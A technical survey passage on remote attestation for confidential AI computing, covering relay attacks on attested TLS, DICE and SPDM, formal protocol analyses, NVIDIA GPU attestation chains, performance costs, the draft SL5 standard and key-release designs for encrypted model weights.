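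Binding also depends on what B's approved software allows. If an administrator of B can use its TPM to sign any data, they can sign A's public key with it, and B's registers will still show a clean start-up. Confidential virtual machines have the same weakness. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, note that AMD's firmware copies the field that software fills in into the report without interpreting it. A verifier should therefore accept only software that puts its own key in the field and gives administrators no other way to request a report.

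In practice the channel is usually TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections. A TLS connection opens with a handshake in which each side sends a fresh public value, called a key share. This exchange lets both sides compute a secret that an eavesdropper cannot. The server also signs the handshake with the long-term private key that matches its certificate. The certificate identifies the service, while the attestation report identifies the software. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that both checks can pass even when they describe different machines. A substitute server can read the client's request, forward it to the genuine service and return the correct answer without the client noticing.

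Designs differ in what they put in the field. A nonce alone does not prevent relaying. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), including the server's certificate does, unless the attacker obtains the private key for that certificate or the chip's signing key. Gu and colleagues show that if the report attests the same long-lived key that the server uses for TLS, an attacker who copies that key can impersonate the protected service from an ordinary computer. Some servers prepare one report in advance and reuse it for many connections. Sardar (2025) points out that the client then has no evidence that the report is fresh for its own session.

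Gu and colleagues built TLSLatch, a system in which the attestation report covers the server's key share for the current connection. The client's computer holds back outgoing data until the report passes. To impersonate the server, a thief who has its certificate key therefore also needs access to a protected environment that the client would accept. In their tests, one-kilobyte requests took 57% to 66% less time than with a design that nests one encrypted tunnel inside another.

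### Keys that depend on the code: DICE

Many network cards, management controllers and other small devices have no TPM. The Trusted Computing Group's Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) gives them a cheaper way to attest, by computing a device's keys from its code.

The factory puts a random secret in each chip. At every reset, the boot ROM hashes the first stage of firmware and computes

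K1 = HMAC(device secret, hash of stage 1)

where HMAC is a hash function that takes a key. The boot ROM then blocks access to the device secret until the next reset, and only afterwards starts stage 1 and gives it K1. Stage 1 derives a signing key pair from K1. Before starting stage 2, it computes

K2 = HMAC(K1, hash of stage 2)

It derives a second key pair from K2 and signs a certificate that contains the new public key and the hash of stage 2. It then passes K2 on and erases K1.

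Suppose an intruder replaces a stage 1 whose hash is 3f9a with one whose hash is c71e. The altered code receives a different K1 and therefore a different signing key, which the manufacturer has not certified. It cannot compute the old K1 because the device secret can no longer be read by the time it runs. If the intruder alters stage 2 instead, the intact stage 1 puts the altered code's hash in the certificate, and the verifier detects the change.

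Legitimate updates change the keys as well. The manufacturer has to certify a new key whenever stage 1 changes, so designers keep stage 1 small and stable. Stage 1 can then certify each new stage 2. Deriving keys from code also helps with recovery. If a flaw in stage 2 leaks K2, an attacker anywhere can imitate that device running that version. The repaired version has a new hash and so a new key, and the verifier can stop accepting the old version. An update can't fix a leak of the device secret, because an attacker can compute every later key from it. DICE does not stop the cuckoo attack either, because a healthy device can still sign a nonce that another machine relays to it.

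### SPDM: attestation inside the server

When a server attests to its own start-up, the attestation also has to cover the devices inside it. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) lets one component query another, even across a circuit board. It comes from DMTF, an industry standards body whose members include AMD, Google, Intel and NVIDIA. The component that sends the queries is the requester, usually the server's main processor or management controller, and the device that responds is the responder.

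In SPDM, the requester and the device first agree on a protocol version, capabilities and algorithms. The requester can then fetch the device's certificate and challenge the device to sign a nonce, which proves that it holds the matching private key. Next, the requester sends another nonce and asks for measurements, such as hashes of the device's firmware. SPDM does not prescribe what a measurement contains, and signing measurements is optional, so a requester that wants proof has to ask for a signature. Finally, the two sides can agree on session keys and encrypt their traffic.

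RFC 9334 calls a server with such parts a composite device. One component, the lead attester, collects evidence from the others and sends the verifier a description of how the parts fit together. An intruder who controls the lead attester can present a genuine report from a healthy accelerator in another server, which is a cuckoo attack within a single machine's evidence. The remedy is again to require the accelerator's report to cover the key for the session that will carry the protected data.

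de Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues (2026), in *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections*, used SPDM for verified boot as well. Their firmware authenticates cards and USB devices and admits only those on an approved list. In emulation, it executed 13% more instructions and used 8% more processor cycles on average during the firmware phase of start-up.

### What formal analyses proved and broke

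A protocol can pass every test its designers think of and still fail when an attacker mixes messages from several runs. Formal analysis searches for such failures systematically. Researchers write each step of the protocol as a rule and add an attacker who controls the network and can read, drop, alter or invent messages. A program such as Tamarin or ProVerif then examines every possible sequence of steps, with any number of runs in parallel. The secrecy of a device's signing key, for example, becomes

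¬∃ device, k, i, j : Created(device, k) at time i ∧ AttackerKnows(k) at time j

which means that in no possible run does the attacker ever know a key k that a device created. The program may return a proof or an attack that breaks the property, or it may never finish.

In *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, Cremers, Dax and Naska used Tamarin to analyse version 1.2.1 of the protocol. The only earlier public security analysis was a three-page list of threats. SPDM borrows ideas from TLS 1.3 but allows more loops, restarts and optional steps, so the many proofs about TLS do not cover it. The protocol was too large for one model, so the researchers built four, one for device attestation and three for the different ways of agreeing on session keys. They proved several core properties against an attacker who could also obtain false certificates in an honest device's name.

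They simplified SPDM by having a single root authority sign every device certificate directly, giving each device one certificate where SPDM allows eight, and always signing measurements. The split into four models was a bigger limitation, because none of them could reveal an attack that moves between two ways of agreeing on keys. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2025) covers all the modes of SPDM 1.2 in one Tamarin model and reports such an attack, which let someone on the network defeat authentication between devices that rely on a secret shared in advance. The paper also repairs the protocol and proves the repaired version secure. A company that relies on SPDM should therefore check that its devices include the fix, since the earlier proofs do not cover this case.

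*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) shows a weakness in two designs for attested TLS, Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF proposal, which send attestation evidence in place of the server's ordinary certificate. The client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE, and one compromised TEE anywhere endangers every such connection. The client can fix this by checking both the certificate and the attestation evidence.

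Even designs without that flaw may be open to relaying. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues modelled seven ways of binding a report to the connection during the TLS handshake. These put nonces, the server's public key, a value from early in the handshake, or a combination of these into the report. ProVerif found relay attacks on all seven. The resulting vulnerability entry, published in March 2026, has a severity of 7.5 out of 10. One IETF proposal was withdrawn in July, and the software company Privasys moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake in September.

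How much this result matters is debatable. The document is an individual submission, not an IETF position. It assumes an attacker who may also hold the server's short-lived TLS key, which the software creates inside the protected virtual machine. *TEE Anchor* also lists a leaked key as a condition for relaying, but treats a leak as requiring a physical attack. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues reply that poor random numbers could also expose the key, and cite AMD Zen 5 processors that sometimes returned insufficiently random values while signalling success. They recommend attesting after the handshake and binding the report to a secret that only the two ends share. This seems sound however likely a leak is, since a service that releases valuable keys can usually accommodate one more exchange of messages. By April 2026 the IETF had set up a working group on attested TLS. According to Sardar (2026),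 who argued for its creation, it is the IETF's first working group with formal analysis in its charter.

*Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) models AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. The model covers attestation, in which the processor signs a report, and the migration of a running virtual machine between servers. The analysis checked secrecy, authentication and freshness, and found that messages between a virtual machine and the processor's security firmware do not identify the physical platform. An attacker can exploit this design weakness to compromise the integrity of attestation reports. The paper suggests small changes that would let outsiders detect a migration to a vulnerable server.

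The result of a formal verification can depend on how much of the system the model covers. Sardar's *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* examines attestation mechanisms from Arm and Intel. Earlier work had modelled only the attestation protocol. When Sardar added the initialisation phase that comes before it, the model violated integrity, freshness and secrecy for the set of components that Intel says a user has to trust.

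*PRA-TLS* (2026) uses Tamarin to analyse a protocol that attests the client instead of the server, with a TPM signing evidence about the client's application code. Tamarin and ProVerif treat signatures as unforgeable. *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve* (Zain, Mähn and Köpsell, 2025) instead gives a computer-checked proof that anyone who could forge an attestation could also break the underlying signature scheme.

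### What the proofs assume

That result shows how directly attestation depends on cryptography. If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 affect a chip's signature algorithm, the proofs about its protocol are still mathematically valid but no longer guarantee security. The symbolic proofs have the same limit because they assume that an attacker cannot forge a signature.

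The proofs also assume that signing keys stay secret. If a model includes a rule that leaks a key, the program shows which guarantees survive, but not how likely the leak is. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) reports that researchers combined firmware flaws to extract the root secret behind attestation from first-generation SEV-SNP chips, and could then forge reports for those chips.

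Sound hardware is a further assumption. According to Asad and colleagues, a user who runs a confidential virtual machine on AMD's technology trusts the company's manufacturing, its handling of root keys and its security firmware. The user also trusts whoever houses the running server not to attack it physically. In a cloud, that is usually the company that also operates the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines), which the design treats as hostile.

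Finally, the reference values have to be right. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". If a developer's build system inserts a back door before the developer publishes the hash, every server that runs the program will attest correctly, and the verifier will approve the backdoored program. No protocol proof covers that case, so someone has to examine the code behind each reference value before adding it to the list.

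## Reverse engineering and documentation: what accelerators measure and prove

A server can produce the expected PCR values while its accelerators run malicious firmware, because the PCRs do not cover the programs on a card's own processors. The server can encrypt data before sending it to a network card or disk, which only moves the data. But an accelerator has to compute on the data, so weights and prompts are unencrypted in its memory, where its firmware can access them. An accelerator therefore needs its own root of trust, signature checks and signed report.

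The fullest public account of such a chain covers NVIDIA's H100, part of the Hopper generation, the first commercial GPUs with a confidential computing mode. In this mode, a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor controls the GPU, and the two encrypt their traffic. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI*, the encrypted channel ends inside the virtual machine, so the user no longer has to trust the host's operating system.

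### Reconstructing the H100's start-up

NVIDIA publishes overviews and the source code of some drivers, but the firmware inside the GPU is closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) inferred how it works from the outside. They added logging to the open-source drivers and recorded which part of the GPU received each message. For closed software, they replaced the libraries it calls with modified copies that recorded the calls. They then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents, which contain more technical detail than its white papers but use broad legal language. Their server had eight H100s, but its software could assign only one GPU to a confidential virtual machine, so they tested one.

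The reconstruction centres on three small processors inside the GPU:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks firmware for the next stage.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) runs the GPU's control software and negotiates encryption keys with the driver.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) decrypts and checks incoming data, and erases GPU memory when a program no longer needs it.

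Some boards also have a separate security controller, made by Microchip, that starts before all three. An NVIDIA engineer gave the order on the company's developer forum as external controller, FSP, GSP and SEC2. Start-up then runs as follows:

1. The external controller and the FSP's boot ROM each check the FSP's firmware.
2. The driver loads two more firmware images from its own package into ordinary memory, where the host could alter them.
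3. The driver sends the FSP the address of the first image, with its hash, public key and signature. The FSP copies the image and then verifies the signature. If it verified before copying, the host could swap the image in between.
4. The first image runs, copies the second into GPU memory and verifies it.
5. The GSP starts the second image. It also agrees on a shared secret with the driver over SPDM, and the two sides derive 44 keys from the secret for different kinds of traffic.

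Gu and colleagues could not observe the handover from the GSP to SEC2, which happens inside the chip. They also could not establish which processor prepares the attestation report, because an NVIDIA conference talk names the FSP and the patents name SEC2. They argue that this does not affect security, since the user has to trust both. That is true for the user, but anyone assessing a flaw in either processor would want to know whether it exposes the signing key. The design also changes between generations. The driver's code suggests that in Blackwell, the successor to Hopper, SEC2 can start the GSP.

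### From a fused key to a signed report

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into fuses in each GPU. Five certificates connect that GPU's reports to NVIDIA.

| Certificate | What signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Its own key | The verifier's stored copy |
| Model | The root key | The driver |
| Provisioner | The model key | The driver |
| Device identity | The provisioner key | The GPU |
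| Attestation | The GPU's fused identity key | The GPU |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it and uses its own copy, because otherwise a compromised driver could present a chain that leads to an attacker's root. The verifier then queries NVIDIA's revocation service about the certificates in the chain.

The GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key, which it computes from the fused secret and the measurements of certain firmware. Changing that firmware therefore changes the key, as in DICE. NVIDIA's verifier also checks that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report.

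The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a firmware component or a setting, and a block of data that gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored in flash memory on the card. The verifier uses those versions to download two reference manifests, which are signed files of reference values. It checks the signature and certificates on each manifest and compares the records with its values. If any record doesn't match, the GPU fails verification. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and send it work. NVIDIA runs online services that verify reports, supply manifests and answer revocation queries, but a user can also run the verifier locally, inside the confidential virtual machine.

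This procedure is weak against rollback. The verifier chooses the manifests by the version numbers in the report, so an old release with a known flaw will match its own manifest. The comparison therefore shows that the firmware is genuine, but not that it is current. NVIDIA can revoke the certificate behind an old manifest, and the relying party can require a minimum version. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which lists the supported combinations of firmware and driver, warns that NVIDIA does not support downgrading a Hopper server from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. The hardware may allow the downgrade, so a minimum version is still sensible.

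The verifier's result gives a relying party more detail than a pass or fail. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes the items in it, including the two version numbers, the status of each certificate chain, whether the nonce matched, whether secure boot was on, and whether the GPU's debug facilities were enabled. The result also carries a warning if NVIDIA has put a certificate on hold, which is a reversible form of revocation. A policy for a GPU that will hold valuable weights should set a rule for each item and refuse any GPU with debugging enabled.

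### What confidential mode hides, and what it leaves visible

A server normally controls a GPU through its registers, small storage locations that hold settings and status. The server's administrator can read and change them through a 16-megabyte window in the server's address space. Confidential mode turns on a firewall that is supposed to block access to most of that window. To test it, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole window four bytes at a time, once with the mode off and once with it on, making about 4.2 million reads each time.

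| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. That is strong evidence that the firewall works, though a zero can mean either a hidden register or an address with nothing behind it. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do, so outsiders cannot judge whether the remaining 1,042 are harmless. The researchers have asked NVIDIA to explain them. Their scan only read the registers, so the host may still be able to write to some.

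Traffic can still leak information after a clean attestation report. The researchers traced six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the route for control commands, the GPU and driver encrypt each command's contents but leave its position in the queue readable. A malicious host could change those positions to reorder, repeat or drop commands. On another route, the duration of a large transfer reveals its size. The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA. They could not assess the route that carries model weights and datasets, because NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software manages it. They expect the software to encrypt the weights, but they infer this only from the keys it requests.

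### The "driver" measurement does not cover the driver

Attestation may not catch a tampered driver, even though one of the two manifests is for the driver. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum called *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer who had expected it to do so reported that verification still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system's kernel.

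According to the reply in the thread, this is because the records cover the VBIOS, the GPU's fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". This agrees with the reconstruction by Gu and colleagues, who found that NVIDIA ships the GSP's firmware with each driver release. The driver manifest therefore lists reference values for GPU firmware under the driver's version number.

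The gap is serious because the kernel module holds the keys that protect traffic to the GPU, and an altered module could copy them to the host without changing the GPU's report. The relying party has to get evidence about the module from the confidential virtual machine's own attestation. As the developer noted, that means using a feature such as IMA, which measures files before Linux uses them, or dm-verity, which checks each block of a disk against a known hash. Measuring only the virtual machine's initial firmware would miss the module.

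A complete check needs a report from the processor and one from the GPU, tied together to prevent a cuckoo attack. The check is no stronger than the processor's signing key, and researchers have used stolen processor keys to pass GPU attestation.

### A rack with many signers

The GB200 NVL72 is a rack that NVIDIA sells as a single machine. Its compute trays hold the CPUs and GPUs, and its switch trays connect the GPUs to each other. Every message between GPUs in different compute trays goes through a switch tray, so the switch tray's firmware matters almost as much as the GPUs' own. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* shows that the parts of a switch tray attest separately, so no single report covers the whole tray.

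| Part of the switch tray | What it attests to | What signs |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | The BMC's firmware | External root of trust |
| FPGA (a reprogrammable chip) | Its configuration | External root of trust |
| Management processor | Its UEFI firmware | External root of trust |
| Each of the two switch chips | The switch firmware | External root of trust |
| Management processor | Boot loaders and some UEFI settings | TPM |

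An external root of trust is a small security chip that sits beside a component and attests to the firmware in that component's flash memory. Each one uses SPDM 1.1, so the Tamarin proofs of SPDM, which cover versions 1.2 and 1.2.1, do not strictly apply. All the signers in the tray use ECDSA P-384, an elliptic-curve algorithm that is not among NIST's post-quantum standards. If the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 extend to P-384, a new firmware release alone may not fix the problem, because the identity keys are in hardware.

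The BMC gathers the SPDM measurements and passes them to the remote verifier. It cannot forge them because it has no access to the signing keys, but a compromised BMC could withhold a report or substitute one from another tray. The verifier should supply its own nonce. The tray's command-line tool treats the nonce as optional, and if the user omits it, the BMC generates one, so the verifier has no assurance that the report is fresh.

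NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* lists published reference values for 28 of the 64 measurements that each external root of trust returns. Those 28 include hashes of the running firmware, of both copies stored in flash, and of the fuses that block rollback. Another shows how many times, if any, someone has installed a debug token, a credential for engineering access. Serial numbers and build dates have no reference values, and NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore measurements without them. That is right for comparing firmware, but an operator who records each serial number and certificate at installation can also detect a report from the wrong tray.

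Some mismatches are harmless. An update first changes one of the two firmware copies, and the chip then overwrites the other with the new version in the background. The copies differ for a few minutes, and a verifier's check during that time will fail.

The TPM's evidence has a larger gap. According to NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements*, only PCR 0 (core firmware) and PCR 7 (Secure Boot settings) have reference values. PCR 4, the register that would reveal a rollback to an old boot loader under the same certificate, has none. The TPM signs the changed value, but NVIDIA has published nothing to compare it with. An operator can record PCR 4 on a healthy tray after each update and use that as the reference. This would catch a later change, but not a tray that was already altered when it arrived.

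The compute trays have a different limitation. NVIDIA's (2026) processor comparison lists confidential computing as not available on Grace, the processor in the GB200, but supported on its successor, Vera. A GB200 rack can prove which firmware it runs, but its Grace processors have no TEE to shield data from a host administrator.

### From one GPU to a whole rack

NVIDIA has gradually extended confidential mode to more GPUs. The eight-GPU mode for Hopper servers, called Protected PCIe, became generally available with NVIDIA's CUDA 12.8 software. It encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but, for speed, leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted. In August 2025, NVIDIA supported confidential computing on only one Blackwell GPU at a time (NVIDIA, 2025). By June 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reported tests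 with all eight GPUs of a server in confidential mode and the links between them encrypted.

| | Hopper | Blackwell (B200) | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one protected group | 1, or 8 in Protected PCIe mode | 1 in 2025, 8 in the 2026 tests | 72 |
| Traffic between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Processor that hosts the protected software | Intel or AMD | Intel in the 2026 tests | NVIDIA Vera |

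Vera Rubin NVL72, the current rack, combines 72 GPUs and 36 processors. VentureBeat described it as the first rack-scale platform to provide confidential computing across processors, GPUs and the links between them. It was in production by June, when Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* listed 11 cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. CoreWeave offered the rack to customers by 1 October, according to Patrizio (2026) in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*.

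NVIDIA says that customers can check Rubin's processors, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload against reference values that NVIDIA supplies. After the confusion over Hopper's driver manifest, a buyer should ask whether "drivers" now includes the kernel module. A buyer should also ask who supplies the reference value for the workload. NVIDIA cannot know in advance the correct hash of a program that a customer wrote, so the customer presumably has to provide it.

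It is harder to prove that dozens of valid reports come from one rack. At a conference in June, two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), listed the current problems as inconsistent implementations, gaps in the standards for attestation policy, and the difficulty of tying separate components together so that an attacker cannot relay or substitute a report. This last problem is the cuckoo attack again, with many more parts to impersonate. The newest version of NVIDIA's verifier result has an optional list of the physical connections between a GPU and its switches, which may help because a verifier could compare it with the rack's known wiring.

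### AMD, Google, Amazon and the open designs

There is much less public evidence about other companies' accelerators, and not enough here to rank their security. The designs differ in who signs the attestation reports. Google designs its TPUs and runs them in its own data centres, and Amazon does the same with Trainium, its chip for AI workloads. A cloud customer of either company who receives an attestation report is relying on keys that the operator issued. The report can help show that an outside intruder has not altered the firmware, but it is weak evidence that the operator or a senior insider has not. When a cloud company rents out NVIDIA or AMD accelerators, the chip maker and the operator are at least separate companies, so an attacker inside one cannot simply use the other's keys.

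SEV-TIO, a feature of AMD's processors, lets a confidential virtual machine check a device's identity and measurements and then give the device direct access to protected memory. Intel's equivalent is TDX Connect. Both follow industry standards, so in principle they can work with any maker's accelerator. Direct access would remove the staging area in unprotected memory where today's GPUs exchange encrypted data with the host. Gu and colleagues note that Linux first supported device authentication and encrypted PCIe links, which connect a processor to its cards, in February 2026. At that time NVIDIA's drivers still used the staging area for both Hopper and Blackwell.

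Open-source projects try to end this dependence on each vendor's private design. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started, is a root of trust that chip designers build into their own processors and accelerators. OpenTitan is an open design for a security chip that can sit alongside other components, as NVIDIA's external roots of trust do. Other groups work on the protocols that such parts use. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components* (2020) covers servers with parts from many suppliers, and a 2023 revision added a common profile for SPDM. OpenPRoT, a project for open root-of-trust firmware, uses DICE and requires SPDM 1.3 or later.

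With an open design, researchers can read the start-up code that Gu and colleagues had to infer. However, an open design does not prove that a particular chip matches it, and someone still has to certify the chip's key. A root of trust also covers only identity and start-up, so the accelerator's maker has to add memory isolation and encrypted links, whose designs may remain closed.

### What the protection costs

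Whether operators turn confidential mode on depends largely on how much speed they lose. Asad and Grunseid measured this loss by running each workload with the protection on and off on the same server, with the same GPUs and disks. The method was sound for the purpose, though both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and so have an interest in a low figure.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Speed lost |
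|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Running a model on one GPU, software as shipped | About 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The large loss in the fourth row comes from the way the serving software schedules its work. It normally prepares the next step while the GPU finishes the current one, but confidential mode makes it wait to read back each new token first. Single-GPU runs with this overlap switched off lost only about 2%. Each command that starts a piece of work on the GPU also takes longer, 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, because it crosses an encrypted channel. The researchers built a test program that sends about 181 commands for each step of text generation. Confidential mode lengthened each step from 2.6 to 6.4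 milliseconds, and the slower commands account for a little over half of the extra time. When the program bundled the whole step into one command, the step took 2.5 milliseconds without confidential mode and 2.6 with it.

Training is different because its slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, and better software cannot remove it by bundling transfers. Loading data is also slower. Each GPU's encrypted connection to the server uses one processor core and is limited to about 10 gigabytes per second, so filling a B200's 183 gigabytes of usable memory takes around 18 seconds.

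NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises near-native performance and no code changes. These results suggest that a customer can have either but should not count on both, since the same single-GPU workload lost over a third of its speed until the researchers changed the serving software. The loss is also hard to measure. One early run showed a 16% loss on a workload whose true loss was 2%, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state that a reboot fixed.

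The study did not measure how long attestation and virtual machine start-up take. These delays occur mainly at start-up, so they should matter little to a server that runs for weeks and more to a service that starts new machines all day. Timing individual commands required enabling the GPU's debug mode, so the study's speed figures exclude those runs. A production policy that forbids debug mode would prevent this kind of diagnosis on live machines.

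### How far this is from SL5

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues sets requirements for accelerators that handle the most sensitive models. NVIDIA's products meet some of them.

| Requirement in the draft | NVIDIA's accelerators |
|---|---|
| An identity key in hardware, with key storage that the host cannot read | Each GPU has a fused identity key |
| Only firmware signed by the manufacturer, with signed start-up measurements | Present on the H100, as reconstructed by Gu and colleagues |
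| Encrypted links between accelerators | Blackwell and Rubin, but not Hopper |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls by itself | Blackwell depends on a TEE in the processor |
| Signature checks on all code, including the programs that do the computing | Blackwell depends on a TEE in the processor |
| Protection against physical tampering | Outside commercial threat models |

The accelerator's dependence on the processor is the most important gap in the table. The draft treats the accelerator as a separate security domain that should stay protected even if the host is compromised. In NVIDIA's current arrangement, an attacker who breaks into the confidential virtual machine gains the driver, the keys and control of the GPU. The driver problem on Hopper is one example, since the GPU's own report would not reveal the altered module.

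A compromised host could copy out secret data by running many small, individually approved operations in a particular order, so checking each program's signature would not be enough to meet the standard. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and find that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. They see promise in two approaches. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that treats the server's processor as untrusted and has the accelerator's firmware check that operations arrive in an approved sequence. The other is to merge a workload into a few large programs that reviewers have already checked for leaks, which needs no help from the chip maker but may be more work for the developer.

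The draft also air-gaps the whole network, but NVIDIA's verification, manifest and revocation services are online. NVIDIA says Rubin supports cached results and fully air-gapped operation. An operator who uses cached revocation data will keep accepting a stolen key until someone carries in a newer list that revokes it, so security depends partly on how often the list is updated.

New hardware features take years to develop, and Thiergart and colleagues urge AI developers to press chip makers for them before the next designs are settled. They leave open whether suitable accelerators will be available by their target date. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which describes the group behind the draft, is more pessimistic, predicting that without a change of course, AI will be able to automate its own research before anyone achieves SL5.

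## Deployed systems: authorisation servers and key release

An accelerator's attestation report protects model weights only if another machine withholds something until the report passes verification. In most published designs, the weights are encrypted and a key server provides the decryption key only after a successful check. This step is called key release, and it makes the key server an authorisation server.

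The key server needs to be attested too, because an intruder who altered its software could copy every key in it. The people who load keys into the server need evidence of what it is running, and a machine that requests a key needs to know that it has reached the real server. Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns that an attacker who controls the host sits between the two and could exploit a flaw in certificate checking to manipulate their traffic. A false key server could not decrypt the real weights, but it might supply a key to altered ones.

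### One request for an encrypted model

Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a rented server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The steps below combine the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic with the one in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a chapter of a reference architecture that NVIDIA last updated in June 2026.

Beforehand, the developer encrypts the weights with a random data key, D. It then encrypts D with a second key, K, which never leaves the key server:

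C = Encrypt(D, weights)

W = Encrypt(K, D)

This is envelope encryption. C may be terabytes long and W only a few dozen bytes. Both can sit in ordinary cloud storage, because neither is any use without K. The developer also builds the virtual machine's image and registers its measurements with the key server as reference values. A request then runs as follows:

1. The rental company starts the image as a confidential virtual machine and gives it all eight GPUs. Under the rules in NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, every GPU in the server must be in confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine, so no other customer can use part of the server.
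2. The verifier sends a nonce, N. Software in the virtual machine creates a temporary key pair and keeps the private half in protected memory. The public half is E.
3. The virtual machine returns nine signed reports. The processor's report covers the virtual firmware, the kernel and the first programs to run, and it includes H(N || E). Each GPU's report covers that GPU's firmware and settings and includes N.
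4. The key server tests the evidence against its policy: N is current, AND the processor's measurement is on the approved list, AND GPUs 1 to 8 all pass, AND the issuers have revoked none of the certificates, AND this requester may use this key. One failed GPU is enough for a refusal.
5. If the developer also wants a human decision, two employees compare the request with the deployment schedule and approve it.
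6. The virtual machine sends W. The key server decrypts it with K to obtain D, encrypts D with E and returns the result, which only the virtual machine can open. The virtual machine then fetches C and decrypts the weights in protected memory.
7. The key server records the decision.

NVIDIA FLARE's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* describes a design for software that trains one model across several organisations. Its short sample policy denies every request unless the AMD processor's measurement equals one stored hash. The measurement covers the kernel and first programs only if the operator starts the virtual machine with a particular option, so the stored hash has to come from a launch with that option on.

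The sample policy also does not cover the GPUs. FLARE checks the processor first and then releases the key to the virtual machine's encrypted disk. A second check covers both the processor and the GPU before the workload starts. A developer who copies this design should encrypt the weights with a separate key and release it only after the second check. Otherwise, the virtual machine could read the weights before the GPUs have been checked.

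Neither reference design requires a person to approve each key release. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server disconnected and connecting it, by hand or automatically, only when a server needs to decrypt weights. A person who connects it can judge whether anyone planned to start this model at this site today, which no measurement covers. Manual connection suits a model that loads a few times a month, but in a service that restarts servers around the clock, people would soon approve requests without checking them.

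NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lists the fields the record should contain. The table shows these fields with invented values for the request above and for a second request made after an intruder has altered the image.

| Field | Approved image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | vm-17 | vm-17 |
| Image version | 42 | 42 |
| Measurement ID | 3f9a | c71e |
| Policy version | 12 | 12 |
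| Attestation decision | Pass | Fail |
| Key-release decision | Released | Refused |
| Time | 09:14 | 13:52 |
| Verifier | verifier-2 | verifier-2 |
| Failure reason | None | Unexpected guest measurement |

The record leaves out prompts, keys and confidential model names, so the security team can read it without gaining access to anything valuable. It also leaves out who approved the request, which an investigator would need to get from the approval system. The investigator would also need archived copies of policy 12 and of the image behind each measurement.

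### Which designs are in use

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) explains how the company was applying the joint paper to its own servers. Most of the software that serves a model changes often, and Anthropic leaves it outside the trusted part. A small loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts weights and prompts and passes them to the accelerator. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build server has signed, and signing requires code review by several engineers. Engineers can therefore change the surrounding software without changing the loader's measurement.

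The loader's attestation came from a TPM. Anthropic judged that features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, and it relied on its cloud providers for physical security and the hypervisor. The June 2025 design would therefore not have protected weights from a malicious cloud provider. Anthropic said that the work was at an early stage and that it was too soon to predict the outcome, so the design counts as a proposal, though the company was already building a version.

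NVIDIA's reference architecture is for a customer that runs another company's secret model on the customer's own machines. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides trust among several parties.

| Party | Trusted to | Has no access to |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Define the approved workload | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
| Customer | Decide what data goes in and which logs remain | Unencrypted weights and keys |
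| Platform operator | Launch the service correctly and keep it available | Unencrypted weights, keys and running memory |
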